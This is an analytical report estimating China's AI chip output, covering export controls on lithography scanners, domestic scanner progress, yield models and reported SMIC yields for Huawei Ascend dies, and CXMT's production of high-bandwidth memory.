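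The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines. According to AI Futures Project, the NXT:1980Di can still enter China with a Dutch licence, but SMIC's advanced lines can no longer get new immersion machines. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 1980-class scanners could still go to certain SMIC sites. Both claims can be true if the licence depends on the factory, but a scanner is hard to trace once it is in China. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography.

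The United States, the Netherlands and Japan do not tighten their export controls at the same time. Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese firms from its rules and relies on their governments to adopt matching ones. According to Patel and colleagues, the matching controls often come six months later or never, which gives Chinese firms time to place rush orders. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan controls re-exports, so a restricted machine can also reach China through a third country. An estimate should therefore treat each rule as taking effect when the last supplier had to stop selling, and should assume that tools bought just before then start work a year or more later.

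Machines already in China still need maintenance. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of them, but not with export-controlled American spare parts. The original MATCH Act would have ended this servicing, but a House committee approved a narrower text in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. That version would have US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and press allies to match American controls on it. The bill had not passed either chamber by October, and the Dutch government rejected it in November.

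Without ASML's maintenance, yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Poor maintenance also lowers the share of time the scanners are in use, which the formula includes. If that share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, 23 scanners on N+2 would print about 35,000 wafers a month instead of 46,000.

### Chinese scanners

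China now makes its own immersion scanners, though nobody outside the project knows how fast they print wafers. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing them by July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered its first five and that customers were starting to test them. About 20 more are planned for 2027, according to The Information, as cited by TrendForce.

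These machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has disclosed their speed or alignment accuracy. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* explains that speed is the hard part because bubbles form in the water and droplets trail behind when the wafer moves fast under the lens, which spoils the alignment that multi-patterning depends on. Its guess for a Chinese machine is a handful of wafers an hour, while a commercial one needs about 100.

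The scanners' speed determines whether they could contribute much to output. Twenty-five scanners running 80 per cent of the time could print 36,500 N+2 wafers a month at 100 wafers an hour, but only 3,650 at 10 an hour. Each scanner would also need immersion resist and a matched coating and developing machine. Chinese suppliers make less than 1 per cent of the resist, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the machines.

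Forecasts for volume production differ partly because they cover different milestones. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion scanners in two to five years. AI Futures Project forecasts a harder milestone, large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners at 7 nm, between 2032 and 2038, based on how long ASML took to make the same progress. China may move faster, since it can copy a known design and hire people who built it, but chipmakers have so far avoided domestic scanners whenever they could buy from ASML. For 2026 and 2027, an estimate of chip output can leave out Aishengna's machines.

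Older types of Chinese lithography machine are further along. SMEE, the longest-established Chinese maker, says in Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* that its dry scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. Dry scanners cannot print the finest layers, but every coarse layer they take over frees time on an immersion scanner.

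An EUV machine is much further off. In early 2025, a government-backed team finished a prototype that contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but, as of the latest reports, had not made a working chip. ASML shipped comparable demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC did not start commercial 5 nm production with EUV until 2020. Based on that precedent, AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV in the late 2030s.

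### Does lithography set the output?

Those who think lithography limits output point out that SMIC cannot easily replace or add to its best machines. The extra exposures needed without EUV take up scanner time, and memory makers want the same scanners. Until Chinese-made scanners can run at production speed, any expansion at 7 nm depends on imports that the Dutch government can stop.

The counterargument is that older scanners are good enough. According to Patel and colleagues' 2023 study, TSMC made more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month on the original NXT:1980i. Their 2025 analysis argues that 1980-class machines can make 7 nm chips, and probably finer ones, for anyone who tolerates or subsidises low throughput and yield. A government could bear the extra cost. The 2023 study estimated that lithography for a 5 nm process would cost 55 to 60 per cent more without EUV. Lithography is only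 about 30 per cent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the whole wafer would cost about 20 per cent more, before counting the extra defects.

Over the past two years, factors other than lithography machines have limited SMIC's output. In late 2024 SMIC had enough lithography scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below, but it made only about 20,000 a month at 7 nm because it lacked etching, deposition, inspection and measuring tools. After SMIC got those tools from SiEn and others, CSIS expected floor space in the Shanghai factory to be the next limit.

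The argument is weaker for 2030, because low throughput means that the same output takes more scanners. The 500,000 extra wafers a month that Nikkei's sources spoke of would need about 250 immersion scanners at N+2's rate and about 375 at N+3's. ASML expects to ship about 130 to all its customers in 2026. Adding that much capacity would require either several years of heavy Dutch exports or Chinese scanners that work at commercial speed.

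An estimate for a nearer year should also include a separate limit for the other tools wherever there is evidence for one, and the lowest limit applies. Multi-patterning makes these tools more likely to limit output, because the self-aligned method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching steps. China is in a better position with these tools than with lithography. Its toolmakers AMEC, Naura and ACM Research already mass-produce machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Inspection and measuring tools are not on that list, so they are the most likely to run short. A factory without enough of them can still start wafers, but its engineers find out more slowly what is ruining the dies. CSIS cites this shortage as one reason SMIC's yield stayed low.

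## From wafers to working dies: yield

If SMIC starts 11,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips, those wafers carry about 10.6 million dies a year. Huawei gets 2.1 million working dies at a 20 per cent yield and 4.2 million at 40 per cent. Published yields for SMIC's AI dies range from 20 to 50 per cent, so yield adds at least as much uncertainty to the estimate as the wafer count does.

### Dies per wafer

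The usual formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter (300 mm) and A is the area of one die in mm². The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second term subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts through, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

For the 665.61 mm² die in the Ascend 910B and 910C, the formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies per wafer. For the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, it gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143. Real wafers hold slightly fewer, roughly 76 and 136, because factories leave a rim of about 3 mm unused and need a narrow gap between dies for the saw. That difference is small next to the uncertainty about yield, so 80 and 143 are close enough.

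### The Poisson model

The simplest yield model shows how fast yield falls as dies get larger. Suppose a wafer has an average of D fatal defects per square centimetre, and picture a die of area A as a grid of n tiny squares. The die has A × D defects on average, so each square has a chance of A × D ÷ n of containing one. The die works only if all n squares are clean, and the chance of that is (1 − A × D ÷ n)^n. As the squares shrink and n grows, this expression approaches the Poisson model:

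yield = exp(−A × D)

A is now in square centimetres, so a 665 mm² die counts as 6.65. A die with one defect on average has a 37 per cent chance of working, because some dies catch two or three defects while others catch none. Turning the formula round gives the defect density behind a known yield:

D = −ln(yield) ÷ A

CSIS's figures for TSMC allow a quick test of the model. When Nvidia moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 per cent of the dies had no defects. Nvidia's main chip on that process had an 826 mm² die, so the model implies about 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, it predicts a yield of 92 per cent for the 83 mm² die of Apple's A12 phone processor. CSIS puts the yield above 90 per cent.

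### Why Huawei shrank its die

Epoch AI's illustrative 70 per cent yield on a 137 mm² phone processor implies about 0.26 defects per cm² (−ln(0.7) / 1.37 cm²). At the same density, a 400 mm² die would yield 35 per cent, a 665 mm² die 18 per cent and an 800 mm² die 12 per cent.

A wafer of dies for the 950 would therefore give about 50 good ones, and a wafer for the 910C about 14. Both chips need two dies, so a wafer would make about 25 950s or 7 910Cs, before packaging losses. Each 950 contains 40 per cent less logic silicon than a 910C, but Huawei gets about 3.6 times as many chips from a wafer. It also gets about twice as much working silicon per wafer, roughly 20,000 mm² against 9,400 mm².

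The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, noted that Huawei's 2026 chip would be less powerful than its best existing one, and saw this as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips at scale. Yield calculations support that reading, but they also show why a smaller die is a sensible response. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) expects that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging would give Chinese firms reasonable yields and large volumes.

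The comparison uses one defect density for both chips, but SMIC makes the 950's dies on its newer N+3 process, which probably has more defects than N+2. N+3 could have many more defects than N+2 before the advantage disappeared. If N+2 has 0.26 defects per cm², N+3 would need about 0.58 for a wafer of the 950's dies to yield only 14 good ones.

### When defects cluster

The Poisson model treats defects as evenly scattered, but in a real factory they bunch together. A faulty machine may ruin one side of a wafer, or one batch of wafers, and leave the rest clean. For the same average density, bunching raises the yield, because several defects on one die ruin only that die.

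Bernard Murphy, an engineer at Bell Labs, allowed for this in 1964 by letting the defect density vary from place to place. He averaged the Poisson yield over a triangular spread of densities, from zero to twice the mean:

yield = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

The negative binomial model has an adjustable amount of clustering:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means heavy clustering, and the formula approaches the Poisson model as α grows. Murphy's triangle has the same variance as the negative binomial with α = 6.

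For dies the size of a phone processor, the choice of yield model hardly matters. When a die has half a defect on average, the Poisson model gives a yield of 61 per cent, Murphy's model 62 and the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 64. The estimates diverge for large dies, and the Poisson model becomes too pessimistic when an analyst extrapolates from a small die to a large one. Murphy's model is a sensible default for large dies when only the average defect density is known. The negative binomial is better when an engineer can fit α to maps of the bad dies on each wafer. Outsiders have no such maps for SMIC, so they have to guess α.

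The table starts each model from Epoch AI's 70 per cent at 137 mm².

| Model | Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Good 950 dies per wafer | Good 910C dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% | 50 | 14 |
| Murphy | 0.27 | 38% | 22% | 17% | 54 | 17 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.29 | 41% | 26% | 22% | 58 | 21 |

Huawei's smaller die gives more chips per wafer in every row, but heavy defect clustering reduces the ratio of 950s to 910Cs from 3.6 to about 2.8.

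### Where the reported yields come from

SMIC does not publish yields for AI dies, and nearly every public figure comes from anonymous sources or bank analysts. In November 2024 Potkin reported for Reuters (*Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*) that the 910C had a yield of around 20 per cent, according to one source briefed on the results. Potkin also reported that the 910B's yield was around 50 per cent, low enough to force Huawei to cut production targets and delay orders.

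TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises a more optimistic Financial Times report from February 2025, which said yield had risen from 20 to nearly 40 per cent in a year. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* says Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent, closer to the industry standard. CSIS's industry sources rejected the newspaper's figure and said the true yield was still 20 per cent.

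Two bank estimates for 2025 fall between the 20 and 40 per cent reports. Wccftech quotes Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho as estimating SMIC's yield at about 30 per cent that year. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley also used 30 per cent for the 910B in 2025 and expected 70 per cent by 2027. Neither bank's 2025 estimate is strong evidence against those reports, since an analyst who had read both might well settle on 30.

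For phone processors, CSIS gives a range of 50 to 70 per cent. An earlier SemiAnalysis study credited SMIC with good yield on the Kirin 9000S, Huawei's 2023 phone processor, because a processor core made by SMIC matched the same core made by Samsung in speed and power use. That comparison shows how well the working chips run, but it is little evidence of how many work. The Kirin 9000S is also small, at around 107 mm² according to 3DTested. At 0.26 defects per cm² it would yield 76 per cent, so a process can have a high yield on phone processors while four in five Ascend dies fail.

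A rumour in July 2025 put SMIC's 5 nm-class yield at 60 to 70 per cent. Wccftech reported that another leaker's source had told him the figure was invented. Even if the rumour was right, it probably referred to a phone-sized die. A yield of 65 per cent for a 140 mm² die corresponds to 29 per cent for a 400 mm² die.

The last column of the table converts each yield with the Poisson model, using 665 mm² for Ascend dies.

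| Reported yield | Product | Source and date | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 910B dies that perform fully | CSIS's sources, early 2025 | 0.24 |
| About 20% | 910C | Potkin, November 2024 | 0.24 |
| About 50% | 910B | Potkin, November 2024 | 0.10 |
| Nearly 40% | 910C | Financial Times, February 2025 | 0.14 |
| About 30% | Ascend 910 series | Mizuho, 2025 | 0.18 |
| 30%, then 70% by 2027 | 910B | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 0.18, then 0.05 |
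| 50–70% | Huawei phone processors, if 107 mm² | CSIS's sources, early 2025 | 0.65–0.33 |
| 60–70% | SMIC 5 nm class, if 140 mm² | Disputed rumour, July 2025 | 0.36–0.25 |

### Dies that work in part

An AI die consists largely of many copies of the same computing core. If a defect lands in one core, the manufacturer can switch that core off and sell the die as a slightly slower product. A source that counts these dies as good will report a much higher yield than one that doesn't.

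Suppose half of the 910B's area consists of 24 identical cores, any of which Huawei can switch off, and a defect anywhere else ruins the die. At 0.24 defects per cm², only 20 per cent of dies have no defects. The yield rises to 36 per cent if Huawei accepts dies with one dead core, 43 per cent if it accepts up to two, and 45 per cent if it accepts any number. CSIS's estimate of 20 per cent and the Financial Times's 40 per cent could therefore both describe the same wafers, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included degraded dies.

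It is unclear how many of these dies Huawei sells. CSIS heard that customers have little interest in degraded Ascends, although Nvidia sells plenty of degraded chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says that most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some computing elements disabled. Both could be true if the standard 910B has one or two more cores than Huawei advertises. A die with one defective core would then be a standard 910B, and only a worse one would count as degraded.

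The yield used to estimate output should be the share of dies that end up in chips customers will accept, including dies with some cores switched off. The conversion to H100-equivalents should then use the speed of the product as sold, so that the switched-off cores do not count as computing power.

### Failures that have nothing to do with particles

A die can be free of defects and still fail its tests because its transistors are too slow or waste too much power. These electrical failures depend mainly on how precisely the factory controls its process, and they don't increase with die area the way random defects do. Counting them as random defects therefore distorts extrapolation from one die size to another. If a tenth of phone dies fail electrically, a 70 per cent yield implies only 0.18 random defects per cm². The predicted yield at 665 mm² then rises from 18 to 27 per cent, even after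 subtracting the same tenth for electrical failures.

Some evidence suggests that even SMIC dies that pass their tests have thin electrical margins. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found that two of its three types of processor core could not hold their rated top speeds. They attributed this to limits on heat, power or stability.

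Misaligned patterns can also reduce yield on N+3. Tom's Hardware warns that the yield of the wiring layers can collapse suddenly once alignment errors exceed the design's tolerance. The three models above would not predict such a collapse because they describe only random defects.

A factory also breaks or scraps some wafers before they are finished. The share that survives is its line yield. Reported yields usually refer to dies on finished wafers, whereas capacity figures count wafers started, so the full calculation is:

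working dies = wafers started × line yield × dies per wafer × die yield

A line yield of 95 per cent is a reasonable guess for an established factory, and a new one will do worse.

### Which figures can be true together

Potkin's two numbers cannot both be ordinary die yields, since the 910C uses two 910B dies and SMIC makes both on the same process. They might be consistent if the source for the 910C counted finished pairs. If half of all dies work and nobody tests them before pairing, a quarter of the pairs will be good, and packaging losses of 25 per cent would reduce that to 19 per cent. Manufacturers normally test dies first, so the match with Potkin's 910C number may be a coincidence. The 50 per cent may also have included dies with cores switched off.

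CSIS's yield figures for the 910B and for phone processors nearly agree. A 20 per cent yield on the 910B implies 72 to 77 per cent on phone processors of 137 to 107 mm², slightly above the 50 to 70 per cent that CSIS's sources reported. Clustering of defects would explain the difference, since with α = 2 a 70 per cent yield at 107 mm² becomes 20 per cent at 665 mm². Spare cores would also explain it. If CSIS's 20 per cent already includes dies with one harmless dead core, the underlying defect density in the 24-core example is about 0.36 per cm², and phone processors should yield 61 to 68 per cent. The bottom of the phone range is harder to accept, because a 50 per cent yield at 107 mm² would leave only about 1 per cent of 910B dies flawless.

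The Financial Times's 40 per cent yield is plausible as a count of sellable dies but hard to believe as a count of flawless ones. A flawless yield that high would imply that SMIC had 0.14 defects per cm², close to TSMC's 0.11 in 2020, and phone processors should then have been yielding well over 80 per cent.

Huawei could probably afford to make Ascends at a 20 per cent yield, although Potkin also says that advanced chips need a yield above 70 per cent to be commercially viable. Even on TSMC's 2020 process, a 910B die would have yielded only about 49 per cent, and Nvidia made a great deal of money from larger dies. If SMIC charges $21,000 a wafer, 50 per cent more than the most Huawei seems to have paid TSMC, two good dies would cost about $2,600 at a 20 per cent yield, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for a 950DT. A low yield matters to Huawei mainly because it wastes scarce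 wafers.

For 910-series dies made in 2025, a central yield of 30 per cent with a range of 20 to 40 per cent covers the credible reports, provided that yield counts only sellable dies. Patel and colleagues provide an indirect check, writing that SMIC could soon make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. Nine per cent of the 45,000 wafers a month they expected at the end of 2025 is 4,050 wafers a month, or 3.9 million dies a year before yield losses. Getting a million good dies from these would require a yield of at least 26 per cent.

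Nobody has published a credible yield for the 950's dies. Ahmad and Wagner consider N+3 less mature than TSMC's comparable N6 process but give no number in their public text. A yield of 30 per cent at 665 mm² on N+2 implies 0.18 defects per cm². N+3 needs perhaps 50 per cent more exposures than N+2. If defects rise in proportion, the density is 0.27 per cm² and the yield at 400 mm² is about 34 per cent. The low end of the range, 23 per cent, starts from CSIS's 20 per cent and assumes the same rise in defects. The high end, 58 per cent, starts from the Financial Times's 40 per cent and assumes no rise.

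### How yield improves

Engineers run wafers, inspect the failures and adjust the machines, so yield tends to rise with the total number of wafers a line has processed. CSIS gives SMIC's low production rate as one reason for its poor yield. Huawei's phones have helped SMIC build volume, because their small dies sell in large numbers even when the process causes many defects. 3DTested describes how SMIC used these dies to refine N+2 before it had to make large AI dies.

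Analysts often model learning as a fixed percentage fall in defect density each time cumulative production doubles. In this model, progress slows unless the factory grows. A line that has processed 240,000 wafers and starts 20,000 a month needs a year to double its total and two more years to double it again.

The reported improvements are easier to compare as defect densities than as yields. The Financial Times described a rise in yield from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, which means that defect density fell by 43 per cent. Morgan Stanley's figures, 30 per cent in 2025 and 70 per cent in 2027, imply a fall of about 46 per cent a year. The two rates are close, but the newspaper's figures are disputed and the bank's are a forecast. If CSIS's sources were right, SMIC's yield in early 2025 was the same as a year earlier, and defect density had not fallen.

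SMIC's learning probably sped up after that, because it obtained the inspection and measuring tools it had lacked in early 2025. It is reasonable to assume that its defect density falls by 30 per cent a year. Starting from a 30 per cent yield on 910-series dies in 2025, that gives 43 per cent in 2026 and 55 per cent in 2027. If Morgan Stanley's 70 per cent counts only flawless dies, SMIC would need about half of TSMC's 2020 defect density to reach it. If the figure includes dies with cores switched off, SMIC would only need to roughly match TSMC's 2020 density. SMIC could possibly do this, because TSMC's original 7 nm process did not use EUV either.

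Raising yield from 30 to 50 per cent increases the number of good dies by two-thirds. At 11,000 wafers a month, yearly output would rise from 3.2 million to 5.3 million good dies, enough for about a million more 910Cs before packaging. To match that at 30 per cent yield, SMIC would have to start 18,300 wafers a month for Ascends and use about four more immersion scanners. Patel and colleagues likewise call yield a lever that raises output without taking wafers from other products.

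The same drop in defect density raises yield much less for small dies. A drop that takes a 910-series die from 30 to 50 per cent would take a 400 mm² die from 48 to 66 per cent and a 137 mm² phone processor from 78 to 87 per cent. By shrinking its AI dies, Huawei has already gained some of the yield that learning would have brought, so forecasts for the 950 should not use the growth rates of the 910 series.

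New factories usually start with a lower yield than established ones, because even with a working recipe they have to tune their own machines. Huawei is staffing plants of its own, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. If an established line starts 20,000 wafers a month at 40 per cent yield and new lines start 10,000 at 20 per cent, the country's average is 33 per cent. The average can therefore fall in a year when every factory is improving, and applying SMIC's best yield to all the new capacity will overstate the number of working dies.

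## Memory and packaging made in the country

SMIC's working dies become AI chips only when there is memory to package with them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's AI servers, confirms that a 910C uses eight stacks of HBM. Chinese factories have made very few stacks so far, and Beijing seems to see this as its main problem. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

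### How a stack is made, and where it fails

An HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which passes signals between the DRAM dies above it and the processor. The factory fills vertical channels in the DRAM dies with metal to form through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals up the stack. It then attaches the wafer to a carrier, grinds down the back until the vias show, and adds tiny solder bumps. Finally, a bonding machine lines up the separate dies and joins them.

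Samsung and Micron bond memory dies by pressing and heating one layer at a time, while SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, which is faster and sheds heat better but works less well with thin dies that warp.

One bad bond can ruin the whole stack, so losses compound with height. If 99 per cent of bonds succeed, 92 per cent of 8-high stacks and 89 per cent of 12-high stacks survive. If 95.6 per cent succeed, the figures fall to 70 and 59 per cent. Real stacks probably do worse as they get taller, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over several, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

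HBM makers test DRAM dies and stack only those that pass, so an estimate should multiply by the die yield only once. If a factory instead bonded whole wafers together without sorting the dies, bad dies would ruin most stacks. *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) gives the yield of such a stack as the product of the yields of its dies. If 35 per cent of dies worked, only about one 8-high stack in 4,400 would have eight good ones.

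### From wafers to stacks

The calculation resembles the one for logic dies, with an extra step for stacking:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

Patel, Xie and Bennett put the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits (Gb) per mm². A 16 Gb die at that density measures 100 mm², and about 640 fit on a wafer. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass their tests and 70 per cent of its 8-high stacks survive assembly, or about 25 per cent overall. A wafer then gives 224 good dies, enough for 28 stacks, of which about 20 work. Each stack of eight 16 Gb dies holds 16 gigabytes (GB).

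The Ascend 950DT needs bigger stacks. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version uses four 8-high stacks of 24 GB, so each die holds 24 Gb. If CXMT matches SK Hynix's density, each die measures 150 mm², about 417 fit on a wafer, and a wafer yields 13 working stacks. CXMT's real density could be higher or lower. If the wafer count includes the wafers for base dies, output falls by about a tenth.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses the same path, treats the figures as year-end rates and applies a five-month delay. The table shows how much those two choices matter for 2026, assuming that HBM wafers grew steadily from zero during 2025.

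| Wafers counted for 2026 | Wafers | 16 GB stacks | 24 GB stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end rate × 12 | 360,000 | 7.1 million | 4.6 million |
| Wafers started during 2026 | 210,000 | 4.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Wafers behind chips finished in 2026 | 106,000 | 2.1 million | 1.4 million |

The bottom right figure is close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000 950DTs. If Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's 1.4 million stacks, and a tenth as many again from XMC, it can finish about 230,000 chips at four stacks per chip and an 80 per cent packaging yield.

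At the same yields, the wafer path gives 4.9 million 24 GB stacks for chips finished in 2027 and 9.3 million for 2028. Yields should improve by then, so these figures are too low if CXMT converts that many wafers.

### Two million stacks or seven million

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Five months later AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gave a best guess of 7 million "dies" for all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 chips. The article assumes eight stacks per chip and a 70 per cent packaging yield, which gives 600,000 chips only if "dies" means stacks. Erich Grunewald, who has forecast China's supply of AI chips, also has a median of about 7 million, with an 80 per cent range from 2.5 million to 18.6 million.

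The gap between 2 million and 7 million stacks could come entirely from different assumptions about when CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month. At 20 stacks of 16 GB per wafer, 7 million stacks take about 350,000 wafers, roughly what CXMT would process if it ran at that rate all year. Two million stacks take about 100,000 wafers, roughly what it would process for 2026 chips if it reached that rate only in December. AI Frontiers gives no wafer count, so this explanation of its number is a guess.

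More optimistic inputs would have the same effect. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice the figure that Wang and colleagues expect for the end of 2026. Yield matters as much as wafer volume. Zakaria cites experts who doubted that CXMT's HBM3 yield would pass 40 per cent before the second half of 2026. At 40 per cent, a wafer would give 32 stacks, and the 210,000 wafers in the middle row of the table would give 6.7 million stacks.

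CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM also earned higher margins in the 2026 memory shortage. About 99 per cent of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and the prospectus for its share sale doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore assume in their forecast that the government will push CXMT to use more wafers for HBM than it otherwise would.

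News from late 2026 favours the lower forecast. On 31 August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, and planned to expand in 2027. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and said limited production would begin within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The 25 per cent yield used above falls within CXMT's reported range, though it was for HBM3.

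If CXMT was only approaching limited production in October, it is unlikely to have processed the 100,000 HBM wafers that the bottom row requires by July. It may have made more than the news suggests, because it had already sent HBM3 to Huawei, and Wang and colleagues expect the two firms to develop custom memory together. A reasonable central estimate is 700,000 stacks of 24 GB for chips finished in 2026, half of the 1.4 million. The range is 200,000 to 2 million, and even the top of it is below Grunewald's.

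XMC adds little to the country's HBM supply for now. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since February 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. At full capacity and with CXMT's yields, the line could make about 460,000 stacks of 24 GB a year. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as many stacks as CXMT, or about 140,000 in 2026, but an estimate of zero is just as defensible.

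Tom's Hardware also reports that CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers CXMT is expected to start. If a unit is a stack, it could package enough stacks for only 90,000 950DTs a year, before packaging losses.

### Huawei's share

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 per cent in 2027 and 65 per cent in 2028, and all of XMC's. The decline is plausible because rival chip designers are expanding, but no sales records support the percentages.

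Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM in 2026 may be higher than 75 per cent. Reuters reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E, and they would not use it in products until 2027. Huawei had HBM3 samples earlier, so it could have taken nearly all the HBM that CXMT made in 2026. In 2027, Huawei's share could fall faster than Epoch AI assumes. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba is a major customer of CXMT and owns nearly 4 per cent of it. That should help T-Head get memory when supply is short.

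The split of memory stacks between Huawei and its rivals matters much less for the national total than for Huawei's own output, because a stack that Huawei doesn't get goes into a rival's chip. The total still depends on how many stacks each rival's chip uses.

### The tools the controls restrict

American controls cover some of the machines that turn ordinary DRAM into HBM. They restrict tools for etching vias, but Zakaria points out that the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura make their own. AMEC advertises tools that etch holes as narrow as 1 micron, finer than the 3 to 5 microns of HBM vias. Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking dies shows that the American firm Lam Research cannot freely sell its via etchers to China but Tokyo Electron can. The controls also cover tools for filling the vias, but not those for cutting the wafers and checking alignment.

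Zakaria says that the controls do not cover the bonding machines used for HBM, while Patel and colleagues say that China cannot freely buy the most advanced ones, from the Korean firm Hanmi. This disagreement has little effect on an estimate, because Patel and colleagues think older machines could do the work more slowly at little extra cost.

As of early 2026, CXMT was not on the Entity List, the US list of foreign firms to which American companies cannot sell without a licence, but XMC and SJ Semiconductor were. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The controls should therefore barely affect the 2026 count, but to reach the 100,000 wafers a month forecast for 2028, CXMT would have to buy more foreign tools or replace them with Chinese ones.

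Skill is a more immediate limit. In Wang and colleagues' model, 65 per cent of CXMT's dies fail before stacking, and 30 per cent of the stacks then fail. Raising the die yield from 35 to 60 per cent would increase output by 71 per cent, while perfect stacking would increase it by 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call stacking CXMT's main obstacle, and mention cracked dies, warping and faulty bonds.

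### Chips that do without HBM

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, if Epoch AI is right that the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. The 950PR's memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT's.

The slower memory suits only part of the work of running a language model. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. This takes a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory does little harm. The chip then generates the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. For each piece, it has to reread the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation, so a chip with slow memory spends much of this stage waiting for data.

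Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for the leading models and for serving them at scale. They are right about decode, but a data centre can use 950PRs for prefill and leave decode to chips with HBM. The 950PR is therefore most valuable to a buyer that already has enough chips with HBM.

Memory hardly limits how many 950PRs can be made. If CXMT's LPDDR is as dense as SK Hynix's DDR4 (0.296 Gb per mm²) and 80 per cent of the dies work, each wafer yields about 1,950 GB of usable memory. The 750,000 chips in Epoch AI's model for 2026 would then need about 5,000 memory wafers a month, under 2 per cent of CXMT's capacity. At the 34 per cent yield estimated for the 950's dies, they would also need about 3,200 logic wafers a month from SMIC, compared with the roughly 11,000 a month that went to Ascends in 2025.

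A model that assumes every chip needs HBM would miss all of these chips. The master formula needs a second term:

chips = y × (min(D₁ ÷ d, S ÷ s) + min(D₂ ÷ d, M ÷ m))

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of good logic dies that Huawei assigns to chips with and without HBM, M is its supply of the slower memory in gigabytes, and m is the amount each chip uses. If Huawei uses every good die, extra HBM lets it make more 950DTs and fewer 950PRs but doesn't raise the total.

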